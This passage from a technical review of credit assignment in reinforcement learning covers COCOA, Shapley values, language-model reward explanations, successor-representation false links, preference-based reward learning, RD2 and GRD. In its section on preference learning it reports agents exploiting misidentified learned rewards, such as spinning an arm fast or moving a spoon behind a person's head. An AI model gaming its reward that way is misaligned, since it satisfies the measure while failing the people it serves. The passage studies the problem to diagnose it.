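- **Exact coefficients and values:** COCOA-reward solved the task almost immediately. It did as well as a method that knew the exact Q-value of every action. The full-state method barely improved on REINFORCE, and neither learned to pick up the key consistently in the episodes available.
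- **Learned coefficients and values:** both versions of COCOA needed fewer episodes than all the other methods. The full-state method beat only REINFORCE.

The other methods included advantage-based methods, a learned Q-value network, and TrajCV, which uses hindsight to subtract the estimated effect of later actions. The Q-value network had to predict the sum of all future rewards, including those from apples, whereas COCOA could handle each kind of reward separately.

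They also tested a variant of hindsight credit assignment that conditions on the total return Z. Pignatelli and colleagues give its credit for the action taken as 1 − π(a | s) / p(a | s, Z). Conditioning on the return removes the irrelevant details of the state but biases the gradient in many tasks. In the kitchen, it gives exactly a third of the true gradient, because an episode without a cup has a return of 0 and contributes nothing.

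As the distance between key and door grew, COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable while the other methods' performance fell. One reason is the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared error of its estimate. In the kitchen, this ratio is 0.2 for the full state and 2 for the reward alone. On the track, REINFORCE's ratio fell in inverse proportion to the distance, while COCOA's stayed fairly steady.

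A second task came from *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The agent makes choices in several contexts and gets each reward after it has moved on to other contexts. COCOA again did best. Its coefficients linked each choice to rewards from the same context, while the full-state method's coefficients mixed the contexts up.

When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one of the apples, COCOA-reward could not distinguish the two and performed noticeably worse. COCOA-feature handled this case because it distinguishes the objects behind the rewards. According to the theorem, the reward alone is the better choice when the coefficients are exact, but a network may learn more easily from slightly more detailed outcomes.

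Small differences in reward can also bring back the original fault. If tea in the red cup earned 1.00 and tea in the blue cup 1.01, the reward would identify the colour, and the coefficients would go back to 2, −1 and −1. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this problem for continuous rewards and suggest treating similar rewards as if they could have come from the same states, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias. COCOA-reward also learns only from steps that bring a reward, so it has little to learn from when rewards are rare. The tasks were small, and the team designed or simplified them to isolate credit assignment, so the experiments are better evidence for the diagnosis than for how much COCOA would help a robot with a camera.

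### Shapley values and luck

COCOA's coefficient describes how an action changes the chance of an outcome on average. It doesn't separate the agent's skill from its luck in a particular episode, which Meulemans and colleagues leave to later research. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) attempts this separation with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. Each member receives the average amount they add to the earnings by joining, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled.

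Here the team consists of the T actions in a recorded episode with return Y. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a set Z of actions to replace.
2. Rerun the episode in a simulator. Replace the actions in Z with new ones from a baseline policy, which in training is the agent's own policy.
3. As long as the state and action match the record, reuse the recorded result. Where they differ, let chance decide again.
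4. Compute f(Z), which is Y minus the return of the rerun.
5. Give action t the credit

φₜ = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z with t) − f(Z) ]

where the sum runs over all sets Z that don't contain t, and |Z| is the number of actions in Z. Computing this exactly would take up to 2^T reruns, so Li and colleagues estimate it from a few random sets. They prove that replacing the rewards with these φ-values doesn't change which policy is optimal.

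In the kitchen example, choosing either cup gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and choosing neither gets −2/3. These are also the ordinary advantages, since the robot makes one choice and nothing is random. The two measures differ when an episode involves several choices or some randomness.

Li and colleagues combined φ-values with PPO and a replay buffer that favours the parts of episodes with large φ-values. They compared this agent, φ-PPO, with PPO, REINFORCE, COCOA and seven other credit-assignment methods. In their 100-step test task, the first action leads either to a skill branch, where the final action decides the reward, or to a luck branch, where a coin flip decides it. Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat φ-PPO. With random noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, φ-PPO did best, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

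In a simpler task, only the first of 100 actions matters. With a noise level of 10, φ-PPO succeeded in all 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. φ-PPO used twice as many simulator steps per episode because of the rerun, but it needed only about a quarter as many episodes as PPO.

On a task that required up to 25 correct choices in a row, with a tempting shortcut at each step, φ-PPO was the only method that still worked beyond 10 steps. Every run started with one perfect episode in memory, so the task tested learning from a known success rather than finding one. φ-PPO reran each episode 16 times, and Li and colleagues concede that it needed fewer episodes but not less total simulation. It also needed the special replay buffer to succeed.

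The φ-values also depend on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues calculated them for a 13-step route through a small grid where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. With random moves as the baseline, almost every step got similar credit, but with a policy that already heads for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost none. Both answers are reasonable, so a designer who wants to know what earned the reward must first decide what the agent would otherwise have done.

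Irrelevant details of the state can still cause trouble because of step 3. Suppose the tea robot takes a red or a blue cup with equal probability, and the kettle then works half of the time. In one episode, it takes the red cup, the kettle works and the reward is 1. If the rerun draws the red cup again, the record supplies the working kettle. If it draws the blue cup, the state no longer matches and chance decides again whether the kettle works. The average return of the rerun is

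0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

so the red cup gets a credit of 0.25, and it gets −0.25 in an episode where the kettle fails. If the state left out the colour, the record would supply the kettle in both cases and the credit would be 0. The errors cancel out over many episodes, as they do in hindsight credit assignment, but they add noise until then.

Li and colleagues prove that an action without a causal effect gets no credit. The proof doesn't rule out credit through an irrelevant detail such as colour, because their model assumes separate randomness for every combination of state and action, so changing the colour changes the outcome in the model. None of their experiments varied how much irrelevant detail the state contained. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any point, and they have not yet tested it on Atari games or simulated robots.

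### Explanations from a language model

People know from common sense that the colour of a cup doesn't matter. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) try to use this kind of knowledge by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explain each reward. The model reads a recorded episode and lists the earlier events that plausibly led to an outcome, each with a weight between 0 and 1. A program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights, without changing the total. The method can then repeat this process for those events.

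One example comes from Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. An agent that collected wood, made a wooden sword and mined stone received 4 points at the end of the episode. The first pass moved the points to these three achievements. The second pass moved some of the points to the steps that made the achievements possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe.

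Corcoll and colleagues trained agents on Crafter with all points awarded at the end of the episode. PPO scored close to random play. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, agents with explanations scored about twice as much as agents trained with LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model. With at most 150 steps, their scores were close. In WordCraft, where the agent combines items to make new ones, every method solved the two-step recipes. Only the agents with explanations solved the three-step recipes, and they scored almost as high as when the program was given the true recipes.

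These results show that outside knowledge can replace a lot of trial and error. But Crafter's rules resemble those of other survival games, and WordCraft is based on a popular game, so the language model's training data probably covered much of what the model had to explain. Neither experiment included a misleading cue. A fairer test of false attribution would add an irrelevant event that usually precedes success, or change the rules so that a familiar tool no longer helps.

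A wrong explanation can also harm learning more than a noisy coefficient. PPO credits an action only with rewards that come at the same time or later. If the language model assigns the whole reward for tea to the step where the robot presses the switch, setting out the cup afterwards gets no credit. The total reward is still correct, but the robot doesn't learn from it to set out the cup, and more episodes won't help if the model keeps giving the same explanation.

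Corcoll and colleagues also report large gains in recommending videos and other media, but these are weaker evidence about credit assignment. In a simulator that ends a session when the user gets bored, the average return rose from 3.8 to 13.2. The language model's explanations had supplied a rule for blocking repetitive recommendations, so the agent benefited from that rule, not from reassigned rewards. In a test on a commercial streaming service's logs, the new recommender reproduced 3.75 times as many of the logged recommendations as one trained only by imitation (95% confidence interval 2.62 to 5.79). The reward in that test was the number of later events that the language model linked to a recommendation, so any irrelevant link would have become part of the goal.

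## False links between features over several steps

Hindsight methods look back from a reward to the actions that came before it. An agent can also learn which features tend to follow which, and calculate values from these links when it needs them. If two features appear together, the agent may link both to whatever comes next, even when only one causes it. If the agent builds long predictions out of short ones, a false link late in a chain also distorts the predictions for earlier features.

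### The successor representation over features

The *successor representation* is a table of predictions, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, trace to a 1993 paper by Dayan. Its original form has a row for each state, with the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to every state from there. The version over features has a row for each feature instead:

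M(f, f′) = expected number of appearances of f′ after f, discounted by γ for each step after the first

The agent can learn this table by temporal-difference learning. Whenever one state follows another, it updates the row of every feature f in the earlier state:

M(f, ·) ← M(f, ·) + α [φ′ + γM′ − M(f, ·)]

Here φ′ is a list with a 1 for each feature in the new state and a 0 for every other feature, and M′ is the average of the rows for the features in the new state. The rule is the same as for values, except that the agent counts features instead of rewards and computes a separate error for each column of the table.

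To get the value of a feature, the agent multiplies its row by the reward r that each feature brings and adds up the results:

v(f) = Σ M(f, f′) r(f′)

If the rewards change, the agent only has to learn the new r, because M contains no rewards. But M depends on the agent's policy, so it may become inaccurate when the policy changes.

Prentis and Bakkour (2022), in *Feature-based learning increases the generalizability of predictive inferences*, simulated agents that had to choose or assemble robots from parts. Agents that learned by feature, with a row per part, learned faster than agents with a row per complete robot, and their accuracy didn't drop on new combinations of familiar parts. With long training, however, the agents with a row per robot did better on the robots they had trained on.

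### How an irrelevant feature acquires value

In a made-up example, feature A leads to B, B leads to C, and C brings a reward of 1. An irrelevant feature D always appears beside B during training, as the kettle's lamp is always lit when the water is hot. Every episode therefore runs

{A} → {B, D} → {C}

Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and start the table at zero. When C appears, the agent updates the rows of both B and D, because both were present one step earlier. Their entries for C rise together, from 0.5 after the first episode to 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. After many episodes, the entries for C and the resulting values are

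- M(B, C) = 1, so v(B) = 1
- M(D, C) = 1, so v(D) = 1
- M(A, C) = 0.9 × (1 + 1)/2 = 0.9, so v(A) = 0.9

D has the same value as B. If D later appears alone, the agent predicts a reward of 1 but receives none. It would choose D over A, which does lead to the reward.

The error also carries over to new tasks. If the reward for C rises to 5, D's value rises to 5 at once, although the agent has never seen D produce anything.

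If the agent keeps learning, each unrewarded appearance of D alone halves M(D, C). But if D appears alone half the time and beside B the other half, then with a small α, M(D, C) settles near 0.5, because C follows half of D's appearances. Further training doesn't bring it down to 0, since the table records what follows D, whether or not D causes it. A's value also falls to about 0.9 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.675, although A still leads to C every time. A's prediction averages those of B and D, so it gets worse when the agent learns that D is unreliable.

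### Why the false share grows with depth

*Overcoming distortion in multidimensional predictive representation* (Prentis and Bakkour, 2025), a preprint that eLife published with its reviews, studies this problem in longer chains. In the task, the agent sees a target and picks starting features that should eventually produce it. Each starting feature sets off a fixed chain of one to four steps. The reward is the number of final features that match the target.

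They ran 250 simulations in each environment. Each state had one feature in some environments and two in others. With two features, two chains ran side by side, and each feature appeared to lead to the next feature in both chains. They compared the ordinary feature-based learner with a *causal learner* that ignored all information from false transitions. Like the designers of CausalPPO in CartPole, they decided in advance what this learner should ignore.

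Agents with one feature per state ended up earning the same reward at every chain length. With two features, the ordinary learner's final performance was worse on longer chains, while the causal learner did about as well as agents with one feature. False links must therefore account for the ordinary learner's loss.

The number of false transitions can't explain why longer chains did more damage, because every step had two real and two false ones at every depth. Prentis and Bakkour therefore measured the false share of each feature's row:

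false share = sum of false entries / sum of false and real entries

This share was larger for features further from the end of the chain. They explain that a real chain always continues in the same way, whereas the false links depend on which features happen to appear together. A feature acquires false links to its partner's next feature, which has its own false links from other episodes, so the possible false paths branch out with every step.

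A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two chains of type A and two of type B, and each episode pairs one A chain with one B chain, with all four pairings equally common. With γ = 1 and a small α, the update rule above gives the following long-run averages for a feature in the first A chain:

| Steps to the end | False share of the row | Link to its own final feature | Link to the other A chain's final feature |
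|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 63% | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The two A chains never run together, but the table links them through the B chains that each has run beside. The false share grows only from 50% to 63%, but the difference between the last two columns, which the agent uses to pick an A feature, halves with every step, from 1 to 0.125.

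An agent with an exact table would still choose correctly, since 0.56 is more than 0.44, but the simulated agents' tables were not that exact. Prentis and Bakkour drew the agents' learning rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so for about half of them, the latest observation counted for more than all earlier ones combined. A high learning rate is harmless if each feature is always followed by the same thing, but it makes the entries fluctuate when the feature's partners change. A lower rate might therefore recover much of the lost reward, but results averaged over all the agents can't show how much.

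Varied partners give the agent some information for telling chains apart. If A₁ and B₁ always appear together, their rows become identical, and the agent can't tell which of them produces which outcome. The effect was milder in the simulations, where features that appeared together more often had more similar rows. The ordinary learner earned more on frequent combinations than on rare ones, and more with familiar options than with new ones. The causal learner showed neither difference.

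### People who build robots

Prentis and Bakkour also tested 100 people on a one-step version of the task. Participants saw a target robot and chose two parts for a "builder" robot, which then produced a new robot. They got a point for each part of the new robot that matched the target. Each builder part determined one part of the new robot, but participants saw both builder parts followed by both new parts, so they had to work out which led to which. They had 72 training trials with feedback and 144 test trials without it.

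The proposed remedy is an *inductive bias*, a prior tendency to prefer some explanations over others. Prentis and Bakkour suspected that people expect related things to cause each other. For half of the participants, each part led to a part of the same type, such as a head to another head. For the others, it led to a part of a different type, such as a head to an arm. If people have this bias, the first group should learn fewer false links.

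The training results support this. In Prentis and Bakkour (2025), *A semantic bias for accurate predictive learning in multidimensional environments*, a short version of the study, real transitions influenced choices more, relative to false ones, when the types matched (difference in regression coefficients 0.875, 95% credible interval 0.187 to 1.588). The preprint gives nearly the same figures but describes the effect as weaker, which must be a slip, because it then treats the result as evidence for the bias. The matching group's reward also depended less on how often a target appeared, as expected if they had learned fewer false links.

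In the test, however, the matching group was no better at handling new options or new targets. Prentis and Bakkour also fitted their model to each person's choices. The model's parameter b, which represents how strongly a person suppressed false links, did not differ between the groups. The feature-based model best fitted 46% of participants, models that treat each robot as a whole best fitted 30%, and random choice best fitted 24%.

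They then ran the 46 fitted feature-based models in environments with two or four features per state and chains of up to four steps. After 1,080 training trials with two features per state, models with b above 0.5 did equally well on old and new options. Models with a lower b did about as well or better on old options but notably worse on new ones. With four features per state, they did badly on both.

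In these simulations, the bias suppresses the false links. Prentis and Bakkour speculate that an inaccurate bias could still help, because any restriction limits how far false links can spread. But in the A, B, C, D example, a bias that suppressed the link from B to C and kept the one from D to C would leave the agent valuing only the irrelevant feature. Such a bias may make the attribution worse even if it reduces the noise in the table.

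### Objections from the reviewers

All three reviewers thought the question important or interesting but doubted how much the experiment shows about it. One pointed out that a task with a single transition can't test what is distinctive about the successor representation. False links can't build up over several steps when the task has only one, so the evidence that they compound with depth comes entirely from simulations. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, a brain-imaging study, reports the same limitation in its own design, where multi-step and single-step features were equivalent.

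The same reviewer objected that the biased update doesn't converge to the correct successor representation, and may not converge at all. It's true that the update doesn't converge to the correct representation, but that is arguably the purpose of the bias. In the example, the correct entry for C in D's row is 1, because C always follows D in training. To learn what D causes, an agent has to learn something other than the successor representation. However, because the biased update doesn't converge to the successor representation, b can't be interpreted simply as a measure of how people learn one.

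Another reviewer noted that with enough training, real links can become much stronger than false ones, and that forgetting the weak links would widen the gap. Whether this works depends on how often features appear together. Forgetting could remove the many weak links that form when a feature keeps appearing with different features, but not D's link to C, which is as strong as B's. The reviewers also questioned whether it is natural to expect a builder's head to determine its product's head, since a robot might need a versatile arm to build a head.

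In their reply, Prentis and Bakkour promise an experiment with several steps, a measure of how related participants think the parts are, and tests of other models, including one in which weak links decay. eLife published the reviews and this reply with the unrevised preprint.

### Learning from a shared error

The simulated agents update each feature's row separately. Standard successor features predict from the whole state, so the results don't necessarily apply to them.

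Models of animal learning often make features share one error. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* explains that the Rescorla-Wagner model adds the predictions of cues that appear together, and the animal learns from the error in that sum. If B and D always appear together and start from zero, each ends up predicting half of C. If D then sometimes appears alone without C, its share falls to 0 and B's rises to 1, because no other division fits both cases. With separate rows, D's link would settle at how often C follows D. A shared error can therefore correct the false link only if there are counterexamples, and the two-feature example at the start has none.

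According to *How common is a common error term?*, animals also seem to use a shared error in higher-order conditioning, where a cue predicts another cue instead of a reward. This is another reason to doubt that people update every feature separately.

False links also depend on how predictions travel back through a chain. In the simulations, the agent updates a feature from its current predictions for the next state, which already contain false links. It could instead keep an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent features, and update them directly when something appears several steps later. In the calculation with two A and two B chains, a trace that doesn't fade would keep a feature's link to its own chain's final feature at 1 and its link to the other A chain's final feature at 0, however long the chain, so the false share would stay at 50% instead of growing. D would still acquire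 its false link to C, because the two are only one step apart.

Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, note that researchers have usually assumed that people use the first method, without comparing it with eligibility traces. Prentis and Bakkour's planned multi-step experiment could help distinguish the two methods if it varies chain length and tests whether false links have more influence in longer chains.

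## Reward functions learned over state factors

An agent with a successor representation has to learn how much reward each feature brings, but it receives the true reward while it learns. For many tasks, such as a robot feeding a person, the true reward is hard to write as a formula, although people can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. Developers therefore often fit a reward function to human judgements and train the agent on its output. This function can also attribute reward to the wrong factors, and the agent then receives no true reward during training that could correct the mistake.

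### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

In *preference-based reward learning*, people compare two recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and pick the better one. The usual model of their choices is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards summed over all the steps of each trajectory. If the sums are 3 for B and 2 for A, people should prefer B 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A comparison doesn't reveal which step or which factor made a trajectory better, so the reward function has to solve both credit assignment problems from a series of one-word answers.

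Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested the method on three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. All three tasks have a known true reward, so a program could make the comparisons instead of people. Tien and colleagues recorded 324 trajectories from an expert agent, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and compared every pair, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three seeds.

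| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The accuracy figures come from trajectories that the reward function hadn't trained on, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the failures. Poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain them either. In every task, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful agent did (last column), so it had optimized the reward well and the fault was in the reward itself.

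Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*. A later paper, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), uses the term *reward confusion* when the cause is a spurious correlation in the comparisons.

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. The Feeding agent moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and then past it, even behind the head. In Itch Scratching, the agent turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

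More comparisons didn't solve the problem. When Tien and colleagues increased the number for Reacher from 780 to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In HalfCheetah, a running task, more data did improve the reward function. With 780 comparisons it scored the worse agent above the expert, but with 52,326 it ranked them correctly. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the inputs.

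### Why optimization leads to the errors

The Feeding failure can be reproduced by hand in a simplified version of the task. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approach from the front, where −|d| equals d, so the learned reward function may be d instead.

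| Spoon's position d | True reward −\|d\| | Learned reward d |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −20 | −20 |
| −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | −15 | 15 |

The learned reward correctly ranks every pair of trajectories that both pass in front of the face. If 2% of the recorded trajectories go behind the head, about 4% of the comparisons involve at least one of these, so the learned reward would be right at least 96% of the time even if it got all of those comparisons wrong.

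An accuracy test averages error over the recorded states, but an agent looks for the states with the highest learned reward, and these are disproportionately states where the learned reward is too high. The agent in this example moves the spoon as far behind the head as it can, because the learned reward keeps rising in that direction.

In Reacher, the error came from joint speed, an irrelevant variable. Speed was correlated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the reward function gave it a small positive weight. This hardly affected the comparisons, because the recorded speeds were moderate. But the agent spun so fast that even a small weight produced a high reward. In the test of MISA, a small weight on x₃ did similar damage to the linear predictor, although the experimenters chose the extreme values in that test, whereas the Reacher agent sought them out.

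A misidentified reward also changes the role of exploration. In the grid-world mazes, an agent that left its usual route received the true reward, which corrected its mistake. An agent that explores with a misidentified reward finds states where that reward is too high, and training reinforces visiting them. The problem in CoinRun is different because the training reward is correct and only the agent's generalization from it goes wrong.

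Tien and colleagues measured the gap between learned and true rewards with the *EPIC distance*, which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. The distance depends on the states used for the comparison. In one experiment, enlarging the reward network reduced the distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on the recorded states but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the states that agents visited in training. On those states, the larger network's reward was roughly uncorrelated with the true reward.

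Tien and colleagues tried to discourage the agent from leaving the recorded states. They trained a classifier to recognize unfamiliar states and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent could exploit the classifier's errors too. They also alternated between training the reward function and the policy for 50 rounds, adding comparisons of ten new trajectories in each round. The reward function still predicted comparisons well, but the agent still did badly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and more rounds or better-chosen comparisons might help.

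### Distractors, noisy judgements and hidden food

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance between fingertip and target and on the force of the motors. The learned reward function also took the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates as inputs. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors a few at a time, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Test accuracy also rose slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the distractors.

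Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding. The misleading variable there is the signed distance to the mouth, which the true reward depends on, so deleting it would make the task impossible to learn. "Causal confusion" describes the Reacher result well, but the Feeding result is due more to recordings that cover only one side of the face.

In one version, the simulated judge sometimes chose the worse trajectory, most often when the two were close. This noise mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs and left test accuracy at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the agents' performance fell sharply. In Feeding, noise brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the recorded states (an EPIC distance of 0.136 instead of 0.165) but took it further away on the states that agents visited (0.164 instead of 0.130), so choosing between the two reward functions by their fit to the recordings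 would have selected the worse one.

Another test hid the food from the reward function, including how much of it reached the mouth or the floor.

| Agent in Feeding | Success | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, food visible | 97.3% | 126.1 |
| Learned reward, food hidden | 4.0% | −120.8 |
| True reward, food hidden from the agent | 99.0% | 128.9 |

The result in the first row is much better than the 60.3% in the main experiment, so the setups must also have differed in some other way. With the food hidden, the learned reward put more weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth, and on a joint angle and two motor commands that are unrelated to the true reward. As a result, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

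The bottom row shows that a policy can feed someone without observing the food. It only needs to move steadily, provided that the reward during training reflects what happens to the food. A factor can therefore be safe to leave out of the policy's input even when it is essential to the reward function.

In the Itch Scratching task, the learned reward function failed even though its inputs contained all the necessary information. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. Larger networks, more preference comparisons and the removal of distractors didn't enable the reward function to learn this combination. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added a single variable that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

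These experiments used fairly small networks, a program as the judge, and recordings from variations on one expert. They show that held-out accuracy can't rule out the problem, but not how often it occurs when people judge varied behaviour and the reward function starts from a large pretrained model.

### RD2 and the division of a reward into parts

One way to limit false attribution is to require each part of a reward to depend on only a few factors. In *RD2*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020) do this for tasks with several sources of reward where the agent receives only the sum. They wanted to speed up learning and did not work with human preferences.

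Their main example is a small grid, Monster-Treasure. The agent gets 2 for reaching the treasure and −2 for colliding with a wandering monster. The sensible division is into a treasure reward, which depends on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and a monster reward, which depends on the positions of the agent and the monster. But infinitely many other divisions also add up to the correct total, and Lin and colleagues list four kinds to avoid:

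- half of the total reward in each part
- the total reward in one part and 0 in the other
- the total plus some function of the agent's position in one part, and minus that function in the other
- the monster reward plus half of the treasure reward in one part, and the other half of the treasure reward in the other

For each part of the reward, RD2 considers the set of factors that predicts that part as well as possible with the least information, measured by entropy. In the ideal division, no part's set lies inside another's, and the sum of the sets' entropies is as small as possible.

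All four bad divisions break the rule about sets. In the second, for instance, the part that is always 0 needs no factors, and the empty set is a subset of every other set. Without this rule, minimizing the entropy would favour the second division over the sensible one. On a 5-by-5 grid where the three positions are independent and uniformly distributed, each position has an entropy of log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits. The second division puts the whole reward in one part, which uses three positions, for a total of 13.9 bits. The sensible division uses the agent's position twice, so it counts four positions, for a total of 18.6 bits.

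The entropy requirement deals with a different error. If the grid had an irrelevant lamp, one part could add a bonus when the lamp is lit and the other could subtract the same bonus. The total would be correct and neither set of factors would contain the other, but both parts would rely on the lamp, and dropping it would make both sets smaller.

In practice, RD2 gives each part i a mask with a value mᵢₗ between 0 and 1 for every factor l, and a network that predicts the part's reward r̂ᵢ from the masked factors. It minimizes

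α(r − Σᵢ r̂ᵢ)² + β Σᵢ log Σₗ mᵢₗ − δ Σᵢ≠ⱼ log Σₗ max(0, mᵢₗ − mⱼₗ)

where α, β and δ are fixed weights. The first term makes the parts add up to the observed reward r. The second keeps the masks small, as a cheap substitute for measuring entropy. The third encourages each mask to include something that the others leave out, and Lin and colleagues found the rule behind it critical in their experiments.

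Only a mask value of practically zero shows that a part of the reward ignores a factor, because the network can multiply a factor with a small mask value back up. In Monster-Treasure, one part had much lower mask values for the agent's position than the other, although both parts needed it.

RD2 found the right factors for both parts. The table gives its predictions in four situations.

| Situation | Total reward | Predicted treasure reward | Predicted monster reward |
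|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2 | 1.85 | 0.13 |
| Monster only | −2 | −0.14 | −1.86 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Both at once | 0 | 1.92 | −1.84 |

The last two rows have the same total reward, but RD2 told them apart without ever receiving the separate rewards.

The errors within each row have opposite signs and almost cancel. This reflects a weakness in the definition as well as in the training. Both parts already depend on the agent's position, so adding any function of that position to one part and subtracting it from the other changes neither the total reward nor either set of factors. The definition therefore determines which factors each part uses but not exactly how much reward each part gets, though this ambiguity doesn't affect an agent that maximizes the total.

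For Atari games, RD2 applies its masks to a grid of features that a network computes from the screen, and the masks change with the scene. In UpNDown, where the agent drives a car, one part learned to predict the 2 points for jumping on another car and the other the 3 points for hitting a flag. Agents with a separate value estimate for each part started slowly but soon learned faster than Rainbow, a strong variant of DQN. They also learned faster than the method in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which can divide rewards only for experience from its own policy. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) instead looked for parts that an agent can collect without collecting the others, which according to Lin and colleagues requires an environment that can restart from any state.

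Lin and colleagues did not check RD2's reward attributions by breaking the correlation between a cue and the reward. Their definition would fail such a test if the cue predicted the reward well enough. Suppose a lamp in Monster-Treasure lights exactly when the agent reaches the treasure. The lamp predicts the treasure reward perfectly and has at most 1 bit of entropy, while the positions of the agent and the treasure together have 9.3 bits. The definition therefore requires the treasure reward to depend on the lamp alone.

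### Generative Return Decomposition

RD2 needs a reward at every step, but in many tasks the agent learns only how well the whole episode went. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced *return decomposition* to address this. It trains a network to predict the final return from the states and actions so far, then uses the change in that prediction at each step as the step's reward. *RUDDER* warns of an "explaining away" problem, in which the network predicts the return from a later state and ignores the earlier action that caused it. For example, a full cup at the end of the episode makes the return obvious, so the network can ignore the moment when the tea robot pressed the switch.

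Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, propose Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), which models where the rewards come from. It assumes that each step has a reward that the agent can't see and that depends on only some of the variables:

next value of variable i = f(Cᵢˢ ⊙ s, Cᵢᵃ ⊙ a, noise)

r = g(Cʳˢ ⊙ s, Cʳᵃ ⊙ a, noise)

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

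Each mask C contains a 1 for every variable that has an influence and a 0 for every variable that doesn't, and ⊙ denotes element-wise multiplication. Cʳˢ therefore marks the state variables that affect the reward, and Cʳᵃ marks the action variables that do. The agent observes the states, the actions and the return R.

One number per episode can be enough to determine the reward function g, because the same function applies at every step. Suppose the tea robot pours tea three times in one episode, the radio is on for five steps and the total reward is 3. In another episode, it pours once, the radio is again on for five steps and the total reward is 1. If pouring earns p and a step with the radio on earns q, and γ is 1, then 3p + 5q = 3 and p + 5q = 1. The only solution is p = 1 and q = 0.

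GRD learns the model and the policy together:

1. Store complete episodes with their returns in a replay buffer.
2. Learn, for each possible link, the probability that it exists. During training, draw the masks at random from these probabilities.
3. Adjust the reward model to minimize the squared difference between the observed return and the sum of the predicted rewards. Adjust the model of f to predict the next state.
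4. Add a penalty that pushes the probability of every link towards zero.
5. Train the policy on the predicted rewards, using only the variables that influence them directly or through other variables.

Senapati and Hanna also learn which inputs to keep, but they train their gates on the agent's own loss, while GRD fits its masks to the observed returns and transitions.

In step 5, Zhang and colleagues describe the selection as including indirect influences of any length, but their formula keeps only the variables that directly affect the reward and the variables that affect them one step earlier. If A influences B, B influences C, and C determines the reward, the formula keeps B and C but drops A.

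Their Proposition 1 states that the masks, the functions and even the unseen rewards are *identifiable*, meaning that the observed data determine them. It needs these conditions:

- The agent observes every variable that matters, and no hidden common cause links the variables.
- Variables don't affect each other within the same time step.
- The noise is independent from step to step and simply adds to the result.
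- The causal links stay the same over time.
- The *Markov condition* and *faithfulness* hold. Together, these mean that the data show exactly the independences that the pattern of links implies, with no others arising by coincidence.

The conditions exclude many of the hardest cases. In Ding and colleagues' driving task, brightness and traffic have a hidden common cause. The two-feature example, where x₂ = 3x₁, violates faithfulness because x₁ adds no information about the reward once x₂ is known, even though the reward depends on x₁.

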